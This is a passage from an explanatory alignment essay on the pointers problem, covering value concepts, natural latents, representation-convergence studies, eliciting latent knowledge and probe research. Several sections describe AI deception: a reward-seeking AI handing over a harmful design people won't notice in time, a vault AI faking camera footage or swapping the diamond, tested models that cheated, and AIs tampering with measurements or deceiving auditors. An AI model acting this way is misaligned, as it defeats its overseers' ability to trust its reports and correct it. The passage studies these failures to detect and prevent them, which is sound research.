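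One commenter on Demski's essay thought that a much smaller practice, such as lighting incense for ghosts, would raise the same issue. If there are no ghosts, ghosts can't fully explain why people light incense. They may also do it to fit in or because they like incense, and the AI might have reason to respect those motives.

People have sometimes had to revise a concept in this way. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes how American law used to give landowners control of everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, this meant that flying over private land risked being trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new concept of ownership seemed right because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. An AI that had recorded only the preference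 for unlimited ownership, and not the reasons for it, could not have worked out the new concept.

### Depression without a variable for it

Depression, Demski's other example, shows that an ontology mismatch can involve something less doubtful than ghosts. We talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that strongly reinforce one another.

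Assuming a hidden condition can be useful even if those psychologists are right. Suppose there are five symptoms, each either present or absent. A full account of how they occur together needs 31 numbers, because there are 32 combinations and their probabilities must add up to 1. A model with depression as a hidden yes-or-no variable needs only 11 numbers. One is for how common depression is, and each symptom has two, for its probability with and without depression. If the smaller model fits the facts about as well, a brain has good reason to use it. People may then come to care about the variable itself, and want depression to end.

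Suppose an AI understands all the links between the symptoms but has no variable for depression. It ought to be better than humans at helping people with depression. But it could go wrong by adopting the goal of convincing people that their depression is cured. It could also fall back on the cruder human model, but that would waste its better understanding.

Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is almost right, but that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure instead of acting on the best one available.

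Demski prefers to start from the point of view of the people who want help. They can watch what the AI does and inspect its design to form beliefs about how well it tracks depression. They need to believe that the AI's estimates are reliably correlated with how depressed someone really is. A correlation with people's own estimates would not be enough, because the AI could produce one by fooling them.

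People can believe that someone else understands depression better than they do. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might trust this person's judgement of how depressed someone is over your own, even if you couldn't follow the theory. Demski therefore proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that people believe track what they care about.

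Unlike a direct comparison of two models, this approach gives the AI a reason to use concepts that people lack. But it depends on people being good at recognising expertise. They can judge a psychiatrist by whether patients recover, and they would need a comparable way to judge an AI.

### Losing one concept or many

In a comment on Demski's essay, Turner doubted that losing a concept would do much harm, describing values as many separate influences on a person's decisions. If you learned that there are no ghosts, the few influences that depended on ghosts would no longer affect you, but you would still want to protect your family.

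That is probably true of most people who stop believing in ghosts. But the person in Turner's example loses one concept and keeps the rest, whereas an AI might lack many human concepts from the start. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Demski said this was the main worry. Hardly anything people value appears in a fundamental description of the world, so an AI might predict events accurately using quite different concepts.

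A commenter replied that tables and happiness don't have to be fundamental for people to want more of them. The AI could find out which concepts people have, improve those concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the improved versions. Demski agreed, but pointed out that not every AI design would do this.

How many concepts an AI would share with us is partly an empirical question, and researchers have spent little time on the concepts that matter most here. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises mathematical work on shared concepts for repeatedly using dogs, trees and volumes of gas as examples. Such work very rarely covers friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate is about values of that kind.

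One commenter on that post proposed honesty as a test case and doubted that a superintelligent AI would have any use for the concept. An ant trap tricks ants into carrying poison home as food, yet we don't call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as something we communicate with. If honesty applies only between agents of roughly similar ability who deal with one another, such an AI may not apply it to us. Another commenter compared ambushes in war with false surrenders. Both are deceptive, but a false surrender seems worse because it abuses a signal that both sides want to keep reliable. On that view, an AI would have reason to be honest with people as long as it had something to gain from communicating with them.

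### Having a concept and pointing to it

Another commenter on Wentworth's post expected an advanced AI to understand English very well, including what a wiser version of the speaker would want their words to mean. If so, the AI's model must already contain variables that correspond to human concepts, and people can pick them out with words.

Wentworth replied that an AI can know what people mean without acting on it. For example, suppose an AI's only goal is to have someone press its reward button, and people promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI will be willing to give them a design with harmful side effects, as long as they won't notice the effects until after they press the button. People therefore need a way to make the AI act only on the right variable.

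The commenter thought that Wentworth had combined two different problems, one about what a word like "ghost" refers to and one about motivation. Suppose you and an alien agree on what happiness is, but the alien still doesn't care whether people are happy. The commenter would call this a problem of motivation. The remedy would depend on the alien, since one might obey a clear sentence while another needed brain surgery.

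Wentworth accepted that these remedies differ, but argued that both require someone to specify the right thing precisely enough. The sentence has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess for itself, and the surgeon has to find the neurons that represent happiness and nothing else.

The commenter's distinction is useful because the evidence now differs so much between the two parts. Language models handle many everyday concepts well, which makes it less likely that a future AI will lack counterparts for most of them. The models METR tested cheated even though they knew users didn't want them to, which fits Wentworth's reply.

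### Whether there is anything to point at

Real people may not have a fixed utility function, as Wentworth's idealised agent does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists many critics of the assumption that a utility function represents human preferences well.

Sotala gives several reasons for doubt. In one psychological test, children see a tray with five treats and another with two, and know that they will get the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats. A utility function fitted to their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats, and they would presumably disagree. Wanting something and liking it also depend on different processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. A single number for each outcome does not show whether it represents wanting or liking.

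Charlie Steiner takes the objection further in *Goodhart*. People are physical systems, and nobody can infer a physical system's preferences without first choosing how to model it. Suppose someone resolves to give up smoking and then lights a cigarette. In one model, they value quitting and the cigarette is a lapse, while in another they value smoking and didn't mean the resolution. Steiner thinks an AI should choose between such models by learning how people want it to model them. It would then have no true values to find and could only compare sets of inferred values with each other.

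This changes the pointers problem more than it removes it. An AI that uses the first model of the smoker still has to know what "giving up smoking" corresponds to, and it also has to decide which model to use.

Wentworth and David Lorell offered a different answer in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). Harry Potter does not physically exist, but you can be right or wrong about him, and thinking of him as one boy makes it much easier to predict what the books and films will contain. Wentworth and Lorell think values are real in the same sense. The brain receives reward signals, and a person's values are whatever consistent set of valuations best summarises those signals.

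Their account also distinguishes a change in someone's values from a discovery about them. If having children changes what a person finds rewarding, their values have changed. Someone who thought they wanted power may find that they hate trampling on others to get it. If they would have hated it all along, they have only learned what their values were. A rush from a drug is neither a change nor a discovery, just as a half-blue television screen is evidence about the television rather than the programme.

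Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, and that a sceptic would be right if no consistent valuations summarised a person's rewards well. Commenters found it hard to draw the boundaries of a person's values even if the claim is true. One pointed out that some drug users sincerely say they value the drug. Another imagined a child who finds dutiful work rewarding because of their friends, but who might have come to love puzzles instead with their parents' encouragement. In either case, the adult's rewards could fit a consistent set of values, and the adult might still be unsure whether to endorse those values.

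## Matching variables in one world-model to variables in another

An AI whose model has variables only for whether a neighbour is rested and has company can't directly act on a person's wish for the neighbour to be happy. It needs a rule φ that maps each state of its own model to the corresponding state of the person's model, or to a probability for each state that might correspond. The AI can then score a state s of its own model by averaging the person's utility function U over φ(s).

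The rule has to fit past observations and keep working when the AI does new things, such as giving the neighbour a rest by turning away all their visitors. If several rules fit equally well, they should differ only in ways that don't matter to the person. The AI also needs to recognise when no good rule exists, so that it doesn't act on the least bad one. And the rule has to tolerate small errors, since two models of anything complicated will rarely match exactly.

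### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early method for finding such a rule when a single agent replaces its own model. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, which would leave its goal undefined.

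De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a table T for every action, giving the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A, giving the probability of each observation in each state. The method looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction. Either map may send one state to a mixture of several, and φ⁻¹ need not exactly reverse φ.

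Good maps let each model stand in for the other. Start with a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for observations as well as states. The method therefore chooses the maps that minimise

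Σ_x [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where x is an action, 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, the new second square matched the old second, and the new fourth matched the old third. The new middle square matched the old second square with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, which is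 what most people would expect.

The result is less convincing for a goal that involves the inner squares. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same map gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503. But if the programmer chose the second square because it was next to the left end, the middle square should be worth nothing. If any inner square in the left half would have been acceptable, it is unclear what the middle square should be worth. The method gives 0.503 in both cases because it preserves predictions and doesn't take the programmer's reasons as an input.

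The neighbour's smile raises the same problem. The person thinks the neighbour smiles 90% of the time when happy and 20% when unhappy, while the AI expects a rested but lonely neighbour to smile 60% of the time. To reproduce that figure, φ has to assign a 4/7 probability to such a neighbour being happy, because 4/7 × 0.9 + 3/7 × 0.2 = 0.6. That probability is the same whether or not the person thinks loneliness matters.

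De Blanc's search also found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, so an agent's goal might depend on where its search began. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same possible actions and observations. To use it between a person and an AI, someone would have to write out the person's world-model as a set of tables, which nobody knows how to do.

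### Conditions that guarantee a match

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when someone can be sure that a variable in their model has a counterpart in a model they have never seen. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice uses a latent variable Λ to explain what the parts have in common, and Bob may use a completely different one.

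Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anything X₁ can tell you about X₂, you could have learned from Λ.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it very precisely from any small region of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the detailed state of one region from that of a distant one.

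The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Alice's variable is either "red" or "blue", and that she can read it from X₁ or from X₂. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent because his variable satisfies mediation, so the two readings of the colour are independent too. If there were still a 70% chance of red, the readings would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. But redundancy means they never disagree, so Bob's variable must determine the colour.

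Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This choice satisfies mediation trivially, because once you know X₁, learning it again gives no further information about X₂. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's variable too.

This looks promising for the pointers problem if Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. The AI's model can be much more detailed than the person's, and its variables don't have to be natural latents. If the person's variable is a natural latent, the AI's model contains enough information to calculate it.

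### Two thousand tosses of a coin

Few variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits of entropy, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss and 0 bits means certainty.

Suppose a coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ is a run of 1,000 tosses and X₂ is another 1,000. If the first run contains 700 heads, the bias is probably within 0.03 of 0.7, and the second run will give almost the same estimate. Once you know the bias, seeing one run doesn't help you predict the other. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

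This depends on the runs being long. If each run were a single toss, a head would raise the probability that the coin favours heads only from 50% to 75%, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate how well the bias determines a simpler variable, whether the first run of 1,000 contains more heads or more tails. They find that someone who sees only the second run has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty. So if Alice tracks the majority and Bob tracks the bias, Bob can nearly always work out Alice's variable, but Alice can't work out Bob's, because a coin that mostly lands heads might have a bias of 0.6 or 0.9.

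Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. They make up only 6% of the possible coins, so the average error is small. But an agent able to choose the coin could pick one from this group every time. A match that works well on average may therefore fail often once an AI chooses which situations occur.

### Why one smile is not enough

The table compares the coin with some other cases.

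| Variable | X₁ and X₂ | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Two distant regions | Nearly | Nearly |
| Bias of a coin | Two runs of 1,000 tosses | Yes | Nearly |
| Bias of a coin | Two single tosses | Yes | No |
| Whether heads are in the majority | Two runs of 1,000 tosses | No | Nearly |
| A neighbour's happiness | Smiles at two meetings | Yes, in the person's model | No |

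Before seeing the neighbour, the person has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the neighbour is happy. Seeing whether the neighbour smiles reduces this to an average of 0.60 bits. A second meeting would give the person more information, but it wouldn't establish redundancy, which requires each observation to be enough by itself.

The person and the AI also make different predictions. Both expect a smile at any one meeting with probability 55%. But if the neighbour's state lasts through two meetings, the person expects a smile at both with probability 42.5%, and the AI with probability 45.6%. Alice and Bob can disagree about the rest of the world, but the theorem applies only if they agree about X₁ and X₂. This restriction is serious when one agent is an AI that people built to predict things better than they can.

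Longer observation might help, as it does with the coin, but even a long record of smiling may not reveal happiness. Two such records would each reveal how often the neighbour smiles, and a miserable shop assistant may smile all day. Happiness itself would be a natural latent only if two parts of the world each revealed it, such as someone's sleep and conversation in one month and in another. Their happiness would also have to stay the same from one month to the next.

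Whether a natural latent exists can depend on the choice of parts. In another example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. A single roll gives little information about the bias, but if the rolls are split into two groups of 500, either group is enough to estimate it well. For happiness, nobody knows which parts to use, and there may be none that work.

### Which concepts are natural

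The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the idea that many different minds will learn the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that captures everything two parts of the world have in common, so a mind with limited capacity has reason to store it when predicting one part from the other. It is also the largest variable that can be read from either part, so a mind that must cope with missing or faulty observations has reason to track it. They add that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it.

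*A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes trying the mathematics on a wider range of cases. Its starting list includes balls in general, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, a container of gas, dogs in general, a dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness. The gas is an easy case, but for monogamy it is hard to say even what X₁ and X₂ should be. Two separate years of a couple's life seem unsuitable, because one faithful year doesn't rule out an affair in the next.

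One commenter doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats are alike mainly in that one person can sit on them. An AI without a body might have little use for that grouping. Another pointed out that words like "pest", "contamination" and "honesty" include a value judgement, so two agents that predict the same events could still apply these words differently if their goals differ. According to the post, an agent's senses, experience and goals are likely to affect its concepts, but the hope is that some concepts are so useful that almost every agent will learn them.

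### Whether separately trained networks agree

Some evidence on this comes from comparing neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar usually get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another.

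Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then calculated the fraction of the ten that matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the fraction reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. They left open whether 0.16 meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

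Their explanation for convergence resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations suit all of them, and larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They expected exceptions, since systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge, and a picture can't easily convey a thought such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Later studies questioned the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Longer lists of numbers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, which gives deeper models more chances to match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues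 shuffled the captions, measured how similar the models then appeared by chance, and adjusted the real scores.

Under centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 under the test that counts shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

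In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then showed that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, the nearest match to a car may be just another car. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that mentions the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between the two types of model held steady only when the researchers increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection, which tests whether the models share broad categories.

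Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of the dispute to differences in how strict the tests are. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so comparing a fixed number of neighbours becomes a stricter test as the collection grows. This explains at least part of the fall. They also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match between layers. For one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 with model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement remains an open question.

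*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate relationships between inputs from the distances between them. One of its tests finds the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs in each of two models, then compares the two sets. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

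### What similarity scores can establish

According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), nobody can assess the convergence claim without specifying what counts as the same representation. Almost any two models can match on a small sample if a sufficiently flexible linear transformation is allowed, but models with different designs will generally fail to match if distances have to agree exactly.

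Pointing an AI at human values depends on whether the AI can calculate the person's variable from its own. Counting shared neighbours does not test this. Suppose two models both record the make and pose of every car, but one weights pose ten times more than make and the other does the reverse. A car will often have different neighbours in the two models, even though each model contains everything needed to reconstruct the other. The low scores from Koepke and colleagues therefore don't show that translation is impossible.

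High scores can be misleading too. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where its activity first indicated whether it would answer correctly. The average CKA score was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the models processed the problems similarly but diverged as they produced answers. In another comparison, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity can therefore come from the models' design rather than their training.

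Usama and Chang also found that the models shared some information about whether their answers were correct, but removing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. Two networks can therefore contain the same information without relying on it. These experiments did not use the correction from Gröger and colleagues, so the exact similarity scores are hard to interpret. The result for untrained models is, however, a good reason to use one.

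Researchers still disagree about how to read the evidence as a whole. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between AI models and the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone doesn't establish what a representation is about, which is the same puzzle as with Petersen's frog.

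The networks in these studies learned from photographs and text that people produced, so their agreement is weak evidence that every intelligent agent would form the same concepts. It is stronger evidence that AIs trained on similar material would. None of the tests compared a network's concept of friendship or loyalty with a person's. Values can depend on small differences, such as whether a friend kept quiet out of tact or to avoid blame, so agreement on broad categories may not be enough.

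### Trusting a model without translating it

Demski's proposal in *The Pointers Problem* requires no translation, because the AI would use whichever models people trust to track what they care about, as they might trust the prize-winning psychiatrist.

Agreement with people's own estimates is the wrong test. Suppose you correctly judge whether someone is depressed in 80% of cases, a psychiatrist does so in 90%, and your mistakes are independent. You and the psychiatrist will agree in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. An impostor who repeats whatever you think will agree with you every time but be right in only 80% of cases, so choosing an adviser by agreement would lead you to pick the impostor over the more accurate psychiatrist.

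People therefore need other ways to recognise expertise, and they can misjudge it. A patient who believes in the four humours might most trust the physician who has studied them longest. An AI that followed Demski's proposal might then adopt that physician's model and bleed the patient. A translator that could detect when a translation fails would at least report that nothing in modern medicine matches the balance of the humours.

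Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. If a hidden variable may not exist outside people's models, people decide what would make one model of it more accurate than another. This is less worrying if their standards include ways of finding mistakes. If the patient also believes that a good physician's patients tend to recover, a few years of records could undermine the patient's trust in the physician. It is harder to think of a similar record for who best understands loyalty or what makes a good life.

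One commenter thought some version of Demski's approach was unavoidable, because something has to connect the human's variables to the AI's. But Demski points out that people may not need to trust the AI's model if they have good reason to expect its plans to turn out well. The AI might stop using a concept such as depression and restate people's values in other terms, provided this fits people's own standards for revising concepts. People would then again have to judge plans they may not understand.

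Both versions depend on what people believe about the AI, and the AI can influence those beliefs. It could earn trust by being accurate, but sounding authoritative might be easier. The language models trained on human approval became more convincing without becoming more correct. Counting only the judgements people formed before the AI spoke to them would exclude misleading influence, but it would also exclude honest explanations, as it did for the garden visitor who hadn't heard about the bulbs.

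## Reading what an AI knows out of its network

Because an AI can win trust just by sounding authoritative, people might prefer to read its beliefs directly from its network. Even if the network represents the thing people care about, someone still has to find that variable among millions of unlabelled numbers and make V refer to it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a vault that holds a diamond.

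### The diamond vault

An AI operates the vault's many locks, sensors and machines. The main part of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search then picks the actions whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

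Most of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge the results by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a glass copy, or makes the camera replay old footage, will get a top rating. More cameras would make the deception harder, but the search might find a sequence that gets past all of them.

However, the predictor must in some sense contain information about the swap, because it could hardly have correctly predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond without representing what the actions did. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers were honest, people could reject any plan for which the answer was "no", even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

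Honest answers could also give V something to refer to. V would require the right utility function to score each future as people would if they had true answers to their questions about it. Christiano and colleagues sketch a scoring rule of this kind for far more powerful AIs. It favours futures in which people are safe and have kept their options open, and it leaves later decisions to the people living then. They think the rule needs only mundane facts, such as whether people are alive, in which case the reporter would never have to translate a concept like loyalty.

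### Two reporters with the same answers

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault. Two different reporters could do well on those cases.

The *direct translator* looks up the facts in the predictor's model and puts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

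The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows an empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect copy | No | Yes | Yes |
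| The diamond is safe, but the camera replays film of an empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |

In the first three cases people can tell what happened, and both reporters match their labels. The reporters give different answers in the last two cases, but adding those cases to the training data would make things worse by favouring the human simulator, whose answers would match the labels. Accidental labelling mistakes have the same effect. If people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong, the direct translator disagrees with 20 labels and the human simulator with none.

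If V relies on a human simulator, it again refers to human answers, in this case the answers people would give after watching the video. A plan that fools the viewers then scores as well as one that protects the diamond.

### An operator who tries to fool the observer

Christiano and colleagues test remedies on paper, through a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other looks for any conceivable case where it fails. They want a method that works in the worst case because one that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

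In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator's label is "no", so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong and the direct translator gets it right.

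The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it fails when the AI exploits something no person would think of, such as an undiscovered fact about transistors. The training data can't include that case because no human operator could have produced it.

AI assistants could first teach people more physics. But acquiring knowledge by training a network may take far fewer resources than explaining that knowledge to people, in which case the predictor would still contain information that its teachers lacked.

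### A penalty for waiting until the end

The other kind of remedy is based on how a reporter gets its answers. The predictor works out what happens in the vault first and calculates the video last. The direct translator can read the diamond's location as soon as the predictor has calculated it, while the human simulator needs the video. Designers could therefore penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's calculation must finish before it can answer. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own calculation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's calculation.

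Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps, computing the diamond's location by step 40 and the video by step 100. If both reporters fit the labels equally well, the direct translator gets the smaller penalty, so training should favor it.

But a thief might first rig the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only then decide whether to steal it. The predictor represents the rigging at step 20. From then on, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the thief may still steal it. A reporter can answer faster than the direct translator by saying "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data, training may produce a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will miss the theft.

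Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect copy, while the human simulator answers "yes" to both. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possible situations that fit the video. Its answers vary without revealing any more about the diamond than the video does.

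In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. The counterexamples show that training *could* produce a bad reporter, but not how often it does, which experiments would have to measure.

### Finding truth without labels

Most of these experiments use probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers its layers calculate on the way to an output. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained one without telling it any correct answers. They gave a language model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations. The probe turned these into two probabilities, p_yes and p_no, that the answer given was true. Training minimised

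(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe gives one of the answers a low probability of being true. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01. A probe that always assigns 0.5 to both answers gets 0.25, and one that assigns 0.9 to both gets 1.45.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had trained on most of those questions. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a tendency to favour one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time.

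They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This was early evidence that a network can encode a correct answer that it doesn't output.

Things other than the truth satisfy the same two conditions. Someone who believes a claim normally disbelieves its negation, so "what a person would believe" is as consistent as the truth, and the formula favours neither. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

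### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately built models whose answers can differ from what they know. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and twelve sets of questions. Each model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but makes a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 31 + 26 = 67.

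The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. Testing on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one the probe learned to track.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful prompts. In a harder test, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best one closed 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of just under 0.8. Probes on the middle layers carried over best, while those on later layers were less predictable.

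The method from Burns and colleagues closed 54% of the gap in the harder test when it was trained on Alice's easy questions. It closed only 15% when it was trained on everyone's questions, as its inventors intended. A likely reason is that "what this character would say" is also a consistent pattern, and half the data now came from Bob.

These results are encouraging because the probes usually generalised to the truth when they could have generalised to the model's output. But in the diamond vault, a probe could instead generalise to a human simulator, which reports what a human observer would believe. Alice's prompts don't test for this because they involve no human observer who is fooled. The researchers had also trained each model to answer correctly as Alice, so there was little doubt that it knew the correct answers.

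### Measurements that someone has tampered with

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a closer match to the vault in computer code. Their vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands, and then three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example of tampering, the protector rewrites the code that reports shine and prints the description. The robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and all three measurements still come out positive.

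A network learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. The task is then to tell real positives from fake ones. The data for this are 5,000 simple examples free of tampering and 20,000 others, 10% of which are fakes that aren't labelled as such.

One of the methods looks for failed tampering. If the three measurements disagree, someone has probably interfered with at least one of them. A probe trained on the network's activations in those cases can then search for the same signs in cases where all three measurements are positive. This depends on failed and successful tampering producing similar activations. It also requires examples of failed tampering, and an AI that tampered only when sure of success would provide none.

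Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond task. Roger and colleagues also used stories in which an AI has to meet a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. The search for failed tampering did best on these but was far from perfect. A probe trained only on the trustworthy stories did worse than guessing, because it tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. In another task, the methods had to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, and none came much closer than the simple baselines to the performance of a probe trained on the truth.

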